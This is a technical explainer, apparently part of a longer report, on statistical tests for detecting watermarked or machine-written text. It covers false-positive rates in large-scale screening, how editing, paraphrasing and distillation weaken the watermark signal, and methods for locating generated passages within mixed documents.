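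Su and colleagues allow more general bets, in which the multiplier can be any function of V that never decreases as V grows and averages 1 under the null. They prove that, if the tester sees only the V values, every e-process worth using against a watermark is a product of such multipliers. They recommend averaging two e-processes, one that adjusts the size of a bet with a fixed shape and one that learns the shape from earlier tokens.

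In their experiments with OPT-1.3B, this average had roughly the same power as the ordinary tests at a fixed length. Aaronson's test was often somewhat more powerful, but at a temperature of 0.5 the e-process was more powerful than the best ordinary test at some lengths. At low temperatures, long stretches of predictable text add noise to a sum of scores, and the ordinary tests sometimes missed slightly more texts as length increased, while the e-process kept improving. These results suggest that a provider loses little power by using an e-process.

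An e-process stays valid when the tester is wrong about what watermarked text looks like, because the bets remain fair and the mistake only reduces the test's power. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* proves this for a test that averages over many possible alternatives. According to the paper, the guarantee fails if the null is violated, for instance through repeated contexts. When a context repeats, the outcome of the bet is already known, so a run of line breaks could multiply the capital by the same factor dozens of times. The tester therefore has to skip repeats here too.

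### Betting on text without a watermark

Chen and Wang apply the same idea to sources that don't use a watermark. At each step, their test takes one new text from the suspected source and one from a pool of human texts, and scores both with an existing detector. If g is the human text's score minus the other text's, the test multiplies the capital by 1 − θg, where θ is a stake it adjusts after each pair. When both sources have the same average score, g averages zero and the bet is fair.

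The researchers tried the test on news about the 2024 Olympics, with machine versions written by three Google models and a pool of 500 human articles from another news dataset. The test required the largest value g can take, which keeps the capital from becoming negative, and the amount by which two human sources normally differ. When the researchers supplied both figures, the best detectors identified the machine source after about 100 articles, and the false positive rate stayed below the chosen level for all ten detectors.

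In practice, a tester has to estimate the size of g and the normal difference. Chen and Wang used the first ten pairs to estimate g and a small human sample to estimate the normal difference. Most detectors that used one of the two scoring models then needed about 300 articles. Some other combinations of detector and scoring model exceeded their stated false-positive rates because g was larger than estimated, which made the bets unsafe.

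The allowance for human differences is the test's weak point. The null hypothesis is that the average scores differ by no more than a chosen amount, but a human news site with an unusually predictable style may differ by more. If it does, the test is certain to classify the site's text as machine-written if it runs long enough. The guarantee of validity at any stopping time applies only to the null hypothesis as stated, not to the claim that a human wrote the text.

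### Screening a million documents

Even a test with a low false-positive rate produces many false positives when it is run on enough documents. Suppose a platform screens a million documents, none of which model A wrote. A test with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 10,000 of them, while a p-value threshold of 10⁻⁶ would reduce that to about one.

If the evidence grows steadily with length, the stricter threshold requires about three times as many tokens. In the two-word example, 90% power requires about 320 tokens at the first threshold and 900 at the second. The stricter threshold reduces false accusations ten-thousandfold, which is worth the extra text when documents are long enough, but a platform can't lengthen a 300-token comment.

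The probability that a flagged document is A's also depends on how common A's texts are. Suppose the platform holds 1,000 documents by A as well as the million innocent ones, and the test catches 90% of A's. At the 1% level, 900 of about 10,900 flagged documents are A's, or 8%. At 10⁻⁶, if the test still caught 90%, 900 of about 901 would be A's. If there were only ten documents by A, even the stricter threshold would flag about one innocent document for every nine of A's.

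In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic says its watermark key can be used to answer the question "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?" A p-value alone isn't enough to calculate that probability, which also depends on how often people in that setting use Claude. The announcement gives no false-positive rate, so a university couldn't calculate the probability even if it knew how many of its students used the model.

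False positives can also cluster, because a watermark test's false positive rate is guaranteed only on average over all possible keys, and a provider uses the same key for millions of documents. If a standard legal notice happens to score high under that key, the detector may flag every document made up mostly of that notice. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of false positives across all keys, but the number for one key can be much higher or lower. A provider can measure the rate for its own key by running the detector on a large collection of text known to be unwatermarked.

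A tester can also run many tests on one document without thinking of it as screening. Most watermark detectors need to split the text into tokens with the same tokenizer as the model that wrote it. In Wang and Li's experiments, the green-list detector detected under 2% of watermarked texts with the wrong tokenizer, compared with 99.6% with the right one, at a 1% false-positive rate. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote the text might therefore run the detector once with each of several tokenizers.

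Wang and Li tried six tokenizers at the 1% level and counted a rejection with any one of them as a positive. The false-positive rate was between 5.4% and 5.8% for the five watermarks they studied, close to the 5.85% expected from six independent tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed rate by the number of tests, so each tokenizer is tested at the 0.17% level. This keeps the overall rate at or below 1%, even if the tests are dependent. The same correction applies when a tester tries several passages or statistics and reports only the lowest p-value.

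Correcting for multiple tests requires a smaller percentage of extra text at stricter thresholds. If evidence grows steadily with text length, allowing for six tests takes about 39% more text at the 1% level and 13% more at 10⁻⁶.

### Detectors calibrated on human text

Most detectors that don't rely on a key or a training transcript report a score without a false-positive guarantee. In early 2026, Zhou and colleagues identified only one earlier exception, a detector from 2025. Their own detector lets the user choose a significance level, 5% by default, and they report that its false-positive rate stays at or below that level. At 5%, it could still wrongly flag 50,000 of a million human-written documents.

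The human texts came from 18 datasets covering eight fields, including medicine, law, news and user reviews. All the datasets were from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, to avoid machine text. Each field supplied the same number of training texts, because detectors tend to do badly on fields with few examples.

A simple way to get a valid p-value from such a collection is to rank the new text among m human texts that played no part in training the detector:

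p = (1 + number of human texts with an equal or higher score) / (m + 1)

This is the same formula as in the order test. It is exact if the new text is exchangeable with the m others, roughly as if all m + 1 came from the same population. The shuffle guarantees this in the order test, but here the tester has to assume that the suspected student or news site writes like the people in the collection.

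Even if the populations match, the false-positive rate is guaranteed only on average across the population. A detector with a 5% rate over eight equally common fields could have a rate of zero in seven of them and 40% in the eighth. A lawyer or a person writing in a second language needs to know the rate for texts like their own, and measuring it would take a separate sample for each group.

The number of human texts in the sample limits how strong the evidence can be. With 10,000 texts, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, so reaching the 10⁻⁶ threshold that a large platform needs would take about a million. In Epoch AI's tests, the commercial detector Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages, but this is statistically compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 0.6%, or 6,000 false accusations per million human texts. Texts from the same dataset also tend to resemble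 each other, so for predicting how a detector will behave on a new kind of source, a collection like Zhou and colleagues' is closer to 18 observations than to many thousands.

Human writing also changes. A sample from before November 2022 has no writing by people who have picked up phrases from chatbots, so it can't be used to estimate how often the detector would flag such people today. Newer samples would address this, but the tester has to be sure they contain no machine text.

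To attribute a text specifically to model A, the tester would have to calibrate on other models' output too, and recalibrate whenever a new model appeared.

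## How editing and further training raise the number of tokens needed

Most of the token counts given so far are for unedited model output. In practice, a student may reword an essay, an office may paste a few generated paragraphs into a long report, and a company may train its own model on replies from another company's model. Each of these changes weakens the signal, so the tester needs more text.

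### The dilution rule

Suppose a test adds up one score per token, as the usual watermark tests do. A token that keeps its signal raises the expected total by an amount d, while a token that has lost it adds only noise. If a fraction f of n tokens keep the signal, the typical z-score is

z = f · d√n / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. The z-score shrinks by the factor f, so getting it back to its old value takes 1/f² times as much text.

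For a green-list watermark with a green share of 0.65, a typical text reaches a z-score of 4 at about 180 tokens. If only a quarter of the tokens keep the signal, the green share drops to about 0.54 and the test needs 16 times as much text, or about 2,900 tokens. About 720 of those tokens still carry the signal, which is four times the original 180, because the other tokens add noise.

A single edit usually affects more than one token, because the key's random numbers depend on the preceding words. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, model each token of an edited text as either signal or noise, depending on whether the edits have affected it. To count as signal, both the token and its context must be intact. If edits hit a share r of the tokens at random and the context is h tokens long, the fraction that survives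 is

f = (1 − r)^(h+1)

Applied to the 180-token example, this gives:

| Tokens changed | Signal left, one-token context | Tokens needed | Signal left, four-token context | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 220 | 0.77 | 300 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 270 | 0.59 | 520 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 440 | 0.33 | 1,700 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 1,400 | 0.08 | 30,000 |

Scattered edits like these weaken the signal more than most real editing of the same extent, because people tend to rewrite whole phrases and leave longer stretches untouched. If someone rewrites a fifth of a text in one block, about 0.8 of the signal survives regardless of the context length, and the test needs only 280 tokens.

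The watermark in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* takes its random numbers from a fixed sequence rather than from the preceding words, and the detector looks for the best alignment between the text and that sequence. With two open models, 35 tokens were reliably enough for a p-value of 0.01 or less, even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. Low entropy can weaken the test more than heavy editing does. With Alpaca 7B, whose answers are more predictable, only about a quarter of the responses reached that p-value, although their median length was around 100 tokens.

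### Paraphrased text

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, give a version of the dilution rule for green lists. If γ is the green share expected by chance and editing leaves a share of γ(1 + ε), reaching a given z-score takes

T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

tokens, so halving ε quadruples the length.

In the same study, fourteen graduate students rewrote answers from Vicuna, an open chatbot, to try to remove the watermark while keeping the length and meaning. The best performers could win $100 gift certificates. On average, the detector still found the watermark after about 800 tokens, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. By the formula above, about 31.5% of the tokens were then green, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

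When detection takes 800 tokens on average, many texts of that length still go undetected. If every writer weakened the watermark equally, detecting nine texts in ten would take about 1,400 tokens. The real figure is probably higher, since some people rewrite more thoroughly than others.

Machine paraphrasing weakened the evidence in each token less, but it often shortened the text. GPT-3.5 cut 600-token passages to about 300 tokens on average. The AUROC was above 0.999 for unedited text. After paraphrasing, it remained above 0.85 for passages of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for passages that were originally 600 tokens long. These results are now mainly of historical interest because current models can rewrite a passage much more freely than GPT-3.5 could.

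### Tests designed for edited text

Li, Ruan and colleagues measured how much light editing weakens the usual tests for Aaronson's watermark. They used 400-token texts from OPT-1.3B at a low temperature and a 1% significance level. Replacing 5% of the tokens with synonyms reduced power from 87.8% to 64.7%, and worst-case changes to 5% of the tokens reduced it to 30.2%. If the context is five tokens long, the dilution rule predicts about 60% for the synonym edits, close to the measured 64.7%.

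Their alternative is a goodness-of-fit test that turns each token's random number V into a p-value of 1 − V. Without a watermark, about 1% of these p-values should be below 0.01, 5% below 0.05 and so on. The test finds the threshold at which the excess of small p-values is most surprising. For example, in a 1,000-token text without a watermark, about ten p-values should fall below 0.01, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If 25 do, the excess is 4.8 standard deviations. The test ignores the few smallest p-values, which would make the statistic unstable. Because it searches over many thresholds, its critical value comes from simulations of unmarked text.

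The theory concerns very long texts in which the signal weakens as the length n grows. The fraction of tokens that keep the signal shrinks as n^(−p). The model's uncertainty Δ, which is 1 minus the probability of its most likely next token, shrinks as n^(−q). No test that uses only these scores can work if q + 2p is above 1. The goodness-of-fit test works whenever q + 2p is below 1, while nearly all tests that add up scores need p + q to be below ½.

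These boundaries are easier to interpret as required lengths. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, they are

1 / (f²Δ) for the goodness-of-fit test and 1 / (f²Δ²) for a sum of scores.

For both tests, the number of tokens needed grows as 1/f², where f is the fraction of tokens that keep the signal. When edits are scattered at random, even the best possible test can't avoid this growth. The new test needs fewer tokens than a sum because it handles predictable text better. With 10,000 tokens and Δ = 0.025, it can work when about 6% of the tokens keep the signal, whereas a sum needs about 40%. With Δ = 0.5, which means less predictable text, the figures are 1.4% and 2%.

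The experiments fit this reading. In the later version of *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, the best goodness-of-fit test missed about 30% of unedited 400-token texts at a temperature of 0.1, compared with about 60% for the older tests. At 0.7, where entropy is higher, Aaronson's test withstood edits slightly better. On poems that OPT-1.3B was asked to recite, the best goodness-of-fit test tolerated up to 39.5% substitutions and Aaronson's test up to 38.0%.

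He and colleagues compared more of these tests on edited text at a temperature of 1. The table gives the share of watermarked texts each missed at a 1% false-positive rate, with 250 tokens after deletions and 300 after synonym changes:

| Watermark | Edit | Best existing score | Li, Ruan and colleagues' test | Anderson–Darling | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's | 20% deleted | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
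| Aaronson's | 20% synonyms | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| SynthID-Text | 10% deleted | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| SynthID-Text | 20% deleted | 6.0% | 7.8% | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| SynthID-Text | 20% synonyms | 5.5% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 11.5% |

The chi-squared test did best on long, repetitive low-temperature text, but it misses about twice as many heavily edited SynthID texts as the ordinary score does. The Anderson–Darling test is a safer choice for a tester who doesn't know whether or how a text was edited.

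### Edits that change how predictable a text is

Tests based on token probabilities, such as the one by Radvand and colleagues, compare how predictable a text is to a model with how predictable the model's own writing would be. An edit that introduces an unexpected word makes the text less probable under the model and moves the score towards that of human writing. Changing a word only weakens the signal in a watermark test, but in these tests it can also add evidence that the text did not come from the model. If edits move the average score all the way to the human level, no amount of extra text will restore the test's power.

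Radvand and colleagues measured the effect on about 5.9 million machine texts and 135,000 human ones, covering 11 models and eight kinds of writing. The null hypothesis was that a human wrote the text. They assumed that the tester had no access to the models that wrote the texts, so a small substitute, Falcon 1B, supplied all the probabilities. The edits applied to the human texts as well, so they could affect false positives too. These are the detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate:

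| Edit | Detected |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Paragraph breaks | 81.1% |
| Alternative spelling | 80.6% |
| Misspelling | 79.8% |
| Swapped numbers | 74.8% |
| Deleted articles | 74.4% |
| Paraphrase | 74.2% |
| Swapped upper and lower case | 72.5% |
| Added spaces | 60.8% |
| Synonyms | 48.6% |

Replacing words with synonyms reduces detection the most, probably because it puts less expected words into an otherwise predictable sentence. Software can remove added spaces before the test. The model and sampling settings mattered more than most edits, with detection ranging from 54.0% to 99.4% across groups of them.

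The experiment has limited bearing on attributing text to one model. Because language models resemble one another, a substitute model can separate machine text from human text but gives little help in telling one model from another. A 5% false-positive rate is also far too high for an accusation. Radvand and colleagues have proved error bounds for unedited text and leave guarantees for edited text to future work.

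### Finding the generated part of a mixed document

Dilution raises the required length much less when the tester knows which tokens to ignore. The length then grows as 1/f instead of 1/f², where f is the fraction of the document that is watermarked. If a quarter of the document is watermarked and the tester scores only that quarter, the 180-token example needs a document of 720 tokens instead of 2,900.

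Kirchenbauer and colleagues try to recover this saving with a windowed test, which searches for the continuous span with the highest z-score. The search has its own cost. A document of 10,000 tokens contains about 50 million possible spans, some of which will score highly by chance. The next table shows how long a single watermarked block must be for a typical p-value of 0.001, assuming a green share of 0.65 in the block and a Bonferroni correction for the number of spans:

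| Document length | Location known | Searching every span | Testing the whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 110 | 380 | 330 |
| 10,000 tokens | 110 | 480 | 1,030 |
| 100,000 tokens | 110 | 590 | 3,300 |

Searching for a watermarked span helps in long documents, because the amount of watermarked text it needs grows only slightly with document length. In short documents, it can be worse than testing the whole text. The correction for testing many spans is somewhat too strict because the spans overlap, so setting the threshold by simulation would lower the numbers in the middle column. If the watermarked words are scattered across the document, no span stands out and searching loses its advantage.

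In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments, the windowed test did much better than the ordinary one when only 10% of a document was watermarked. Their results for a 25% share are harder to interpret because their paper gives two conflicting AUROC figures for a 600-token document with 150 watermarked tokens, above 0.95 in the introduction and below 0.85 in the results section.

A detector can also estimate where the watermarked part begins and ends. Li, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, slide a window along the text and compute a p-value at each position. In unmarked stretches the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while in watermarked ones they cluster near 0. The method places a boundary where the p-values before and after differ most, checks that the difference is significant, and repeats the search within each part. For a text of m tokens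 and a window of B, the error in a single boundary is at most of the order of

√( mB · log(m/B) ) / D

where D, which is at most 1, measures how different the two sets of p-values are. With 1,000 tokens, a 20-token window, D = 1 and a constant of 1, that is 280 tokens. The method may well be more accurate in practice, but this guarantee is too loose for deciding who wrote a particular sentence.

Choosing a passage because it looks suspicious also biases any later test of that passage. If a search stops at the first token with a p-value below 0.01, that token will look significant even in a text with no watermark. *FissionGuard* avoids this by adding random noise to split each token's p-value into two values, which are independent if the token is unmarked. It uses one value to find the passage and the other to test it. An even split weakens the signal in each value by a factor of √2, so the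 final test needs about twice as many tokens as it would for a passage chosen in advance.

*FissionGuard* tests the null hypothesis that at most a chosen share of a passage, 25% by default, is watermarked. This is a stricter standard than the usual null of no watermark, which a single generated sentence could violate. The test leaves out the permitted share of tokens, starting with those with the strongest evidence of a watermark, and checks whether the rest still look watermarked. The experiments targeted a false discovery rate of 10%, meaning that on average up to one in ten reported passages could be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for choosing which documents to review, but it is too high for disciplining their authors.

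Readers often want to change which part of a text they examine after seeing the evidence. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives lower bounds on the watermarked share that hold for every possible selection at once. Each token gets a score that is equally likely to be positive or negative if the token is unmarked. The method uses the sizes of the scores to learn where evidence clusters, and uses the signs only for the test. Because the size of an unmarked token's score doesn't help predict its sign, a poor guess about the clusters reduces power without causing extra false positives.

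One test of the method used a 5,454-token review of a database failure, which combined excerpts from a real report with analyses by the open model Qwen3.5-9B. After light editing, the generated sections had 2,095 tokens, and 2,008 usable tokens still carried the signal. The method detected the watermark and gave lower bounds on how much of selected passages the model wrote. Testing related passages together gave a sharper bound. The method counts words that lost their signal in editing as unmarked, so the bounds tend to understate how much the model wrote.

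Kashtan and Kipnis (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, study the reverse problem of finding human edits in a document that a model mostly wrote, without using a watermark. Their null hypothesis is that the model wrote every sentence. They measure how surprising each sentence is to a language model and compare it with sentences of the same length that the suspected model is known to have written. This gives one p-value per sentence. A statistic called Higher Criticism then checks whether there are too many small p-values. If p₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest of n, it takes the largest value of

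√n · ( j/n − p₍ⱼ₎ ) / √( (j/n)(1 − j/n) )

over the smallest quarter of the p-values. For example, if ten of 100 sentences have p-values of 0.01 or less, the statistic is at least 3.

The method also lists the sentences that contributed most to the result, but the model may have written some of them. It doesn't work for sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, so Kashtan and Kipnis leave those out. A document that passes the test may still contain edits, since a few plain human sentences can be as predictable as the model's.

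### Training on watermarked text

Tests based on training order would probably miss distillation, in which a company trains a new model on a competitor's replies. But if the replies carried a watermark, the new model may learn some of the watermark's bias. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues call this effect radioactivity (*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, 2024). The null hypothesis of their test is that the suspected model did not train on the watermarked output.

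In their main experiment, Llama 2 7B wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with a green-list watermark. They fine-tuned an older model, Llama 1 7B, on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked pairs. The results depended on whether the tester had the suspected model's weights and had kept the replies that went into its training:

| Access to the suspected model | Replies on file | Share of watermarked training data | P-value |
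|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Text only | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | No | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Text only | No | About 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

The test scored 225,000 tokens when the weights were available and 600,000 when only text was. Those 600,000 came from about 1.5 million tokens written by the suspected model, which take roughly 10,000 queries to generate.

The new model retains little of the watermark. About 100 tokens of the original text gave a p-value of 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to a green share of about 46%, compared with 25% by chance. For the new model, 225,000 tokens gave a p-value of 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a green share of 25.4%. The excess over chance is about a fiftieth of what it was, and the dilution rule accounts for the more than 2,000-fold increase in length.

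The new model can learn even this trace only for token pairs that appeared in its training data, because the key creates a separate green list for each pair of preceding tokens. A tester who has the suspected model's weights therefore runs it on text that the original model wrote and checks whether the next tokens it predicts are green. A tester who has only the suspected model's replies scores just the tokens whose context occurs often in the original model's output. When 1% of the training data was watermarked and the original model's replies were on file, this filter lowered the p-value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² at 75,000 tokens.

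The prompts in these tests are themselves watermarked, which can cause false positives, because a model that repeats words from its prompt will produce green tokens even if it hasn't learned the watermark. When Sander and colleagues didn't correct for this, models with no watermarked training data had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the text-only test. Skipping token combinations that had already appeared in the prompt or earlier in the test raised the average to 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

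The length of the watermark's context makes a large difference. Sander and colleagues trained models entirely on watermarked text and scored 30,000 tokens of their output:

| Context length | Green lists | Aaronson's watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 2 tokens | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 4 tokens | 0.04 | 0.002 |

A longer context has many more possible combinations, so each one appears less often in training and the model learns less about it.

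The result also depends on the subject and language of the text tested. When a model was trained on English text, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ for English prompts but between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² for prompts in four other languages, with 250,000 tokens scored per language. A tester who doesn't know what the rival collected can test several kinds of text and combine the p-values.

Further training weakens the trace but does not necessarily remove it. In one experiment, 10% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked, and the test gave an average p-value of 10⁻¹⁵. After a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text, the average rose to 10⁻⁸. The z-score fell from about 7.9 to 5.6, or 71% of its original value, so the tester would need about twice as many tokens to reach the original p-value.

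*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) uses the same method to check whether a developer trained a model on the questions in a published test. The test's power depends on conditions including the strength of the watermark, the size of the model and the proportion of training tokens that are watermarked. That proportion is a concern for distillation because replies that make up 5% of a small fine-tuning set may be a tiny fraction of the data for a model trained from scratch, where the trace could be much weaker.

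A positive result shows that the suspected model was trained on watermarked text, but not how that text got into its training data. Sander and colleagues note that this can happen by accident, for example when people paid to write training examples use a chatbot. The text could also come from web pages, since large providers now watermark their models' text and some of it ends up online. A developer who wants to prove deliberate copying would also need evidence of how the rival obtained the replies, such as account records.
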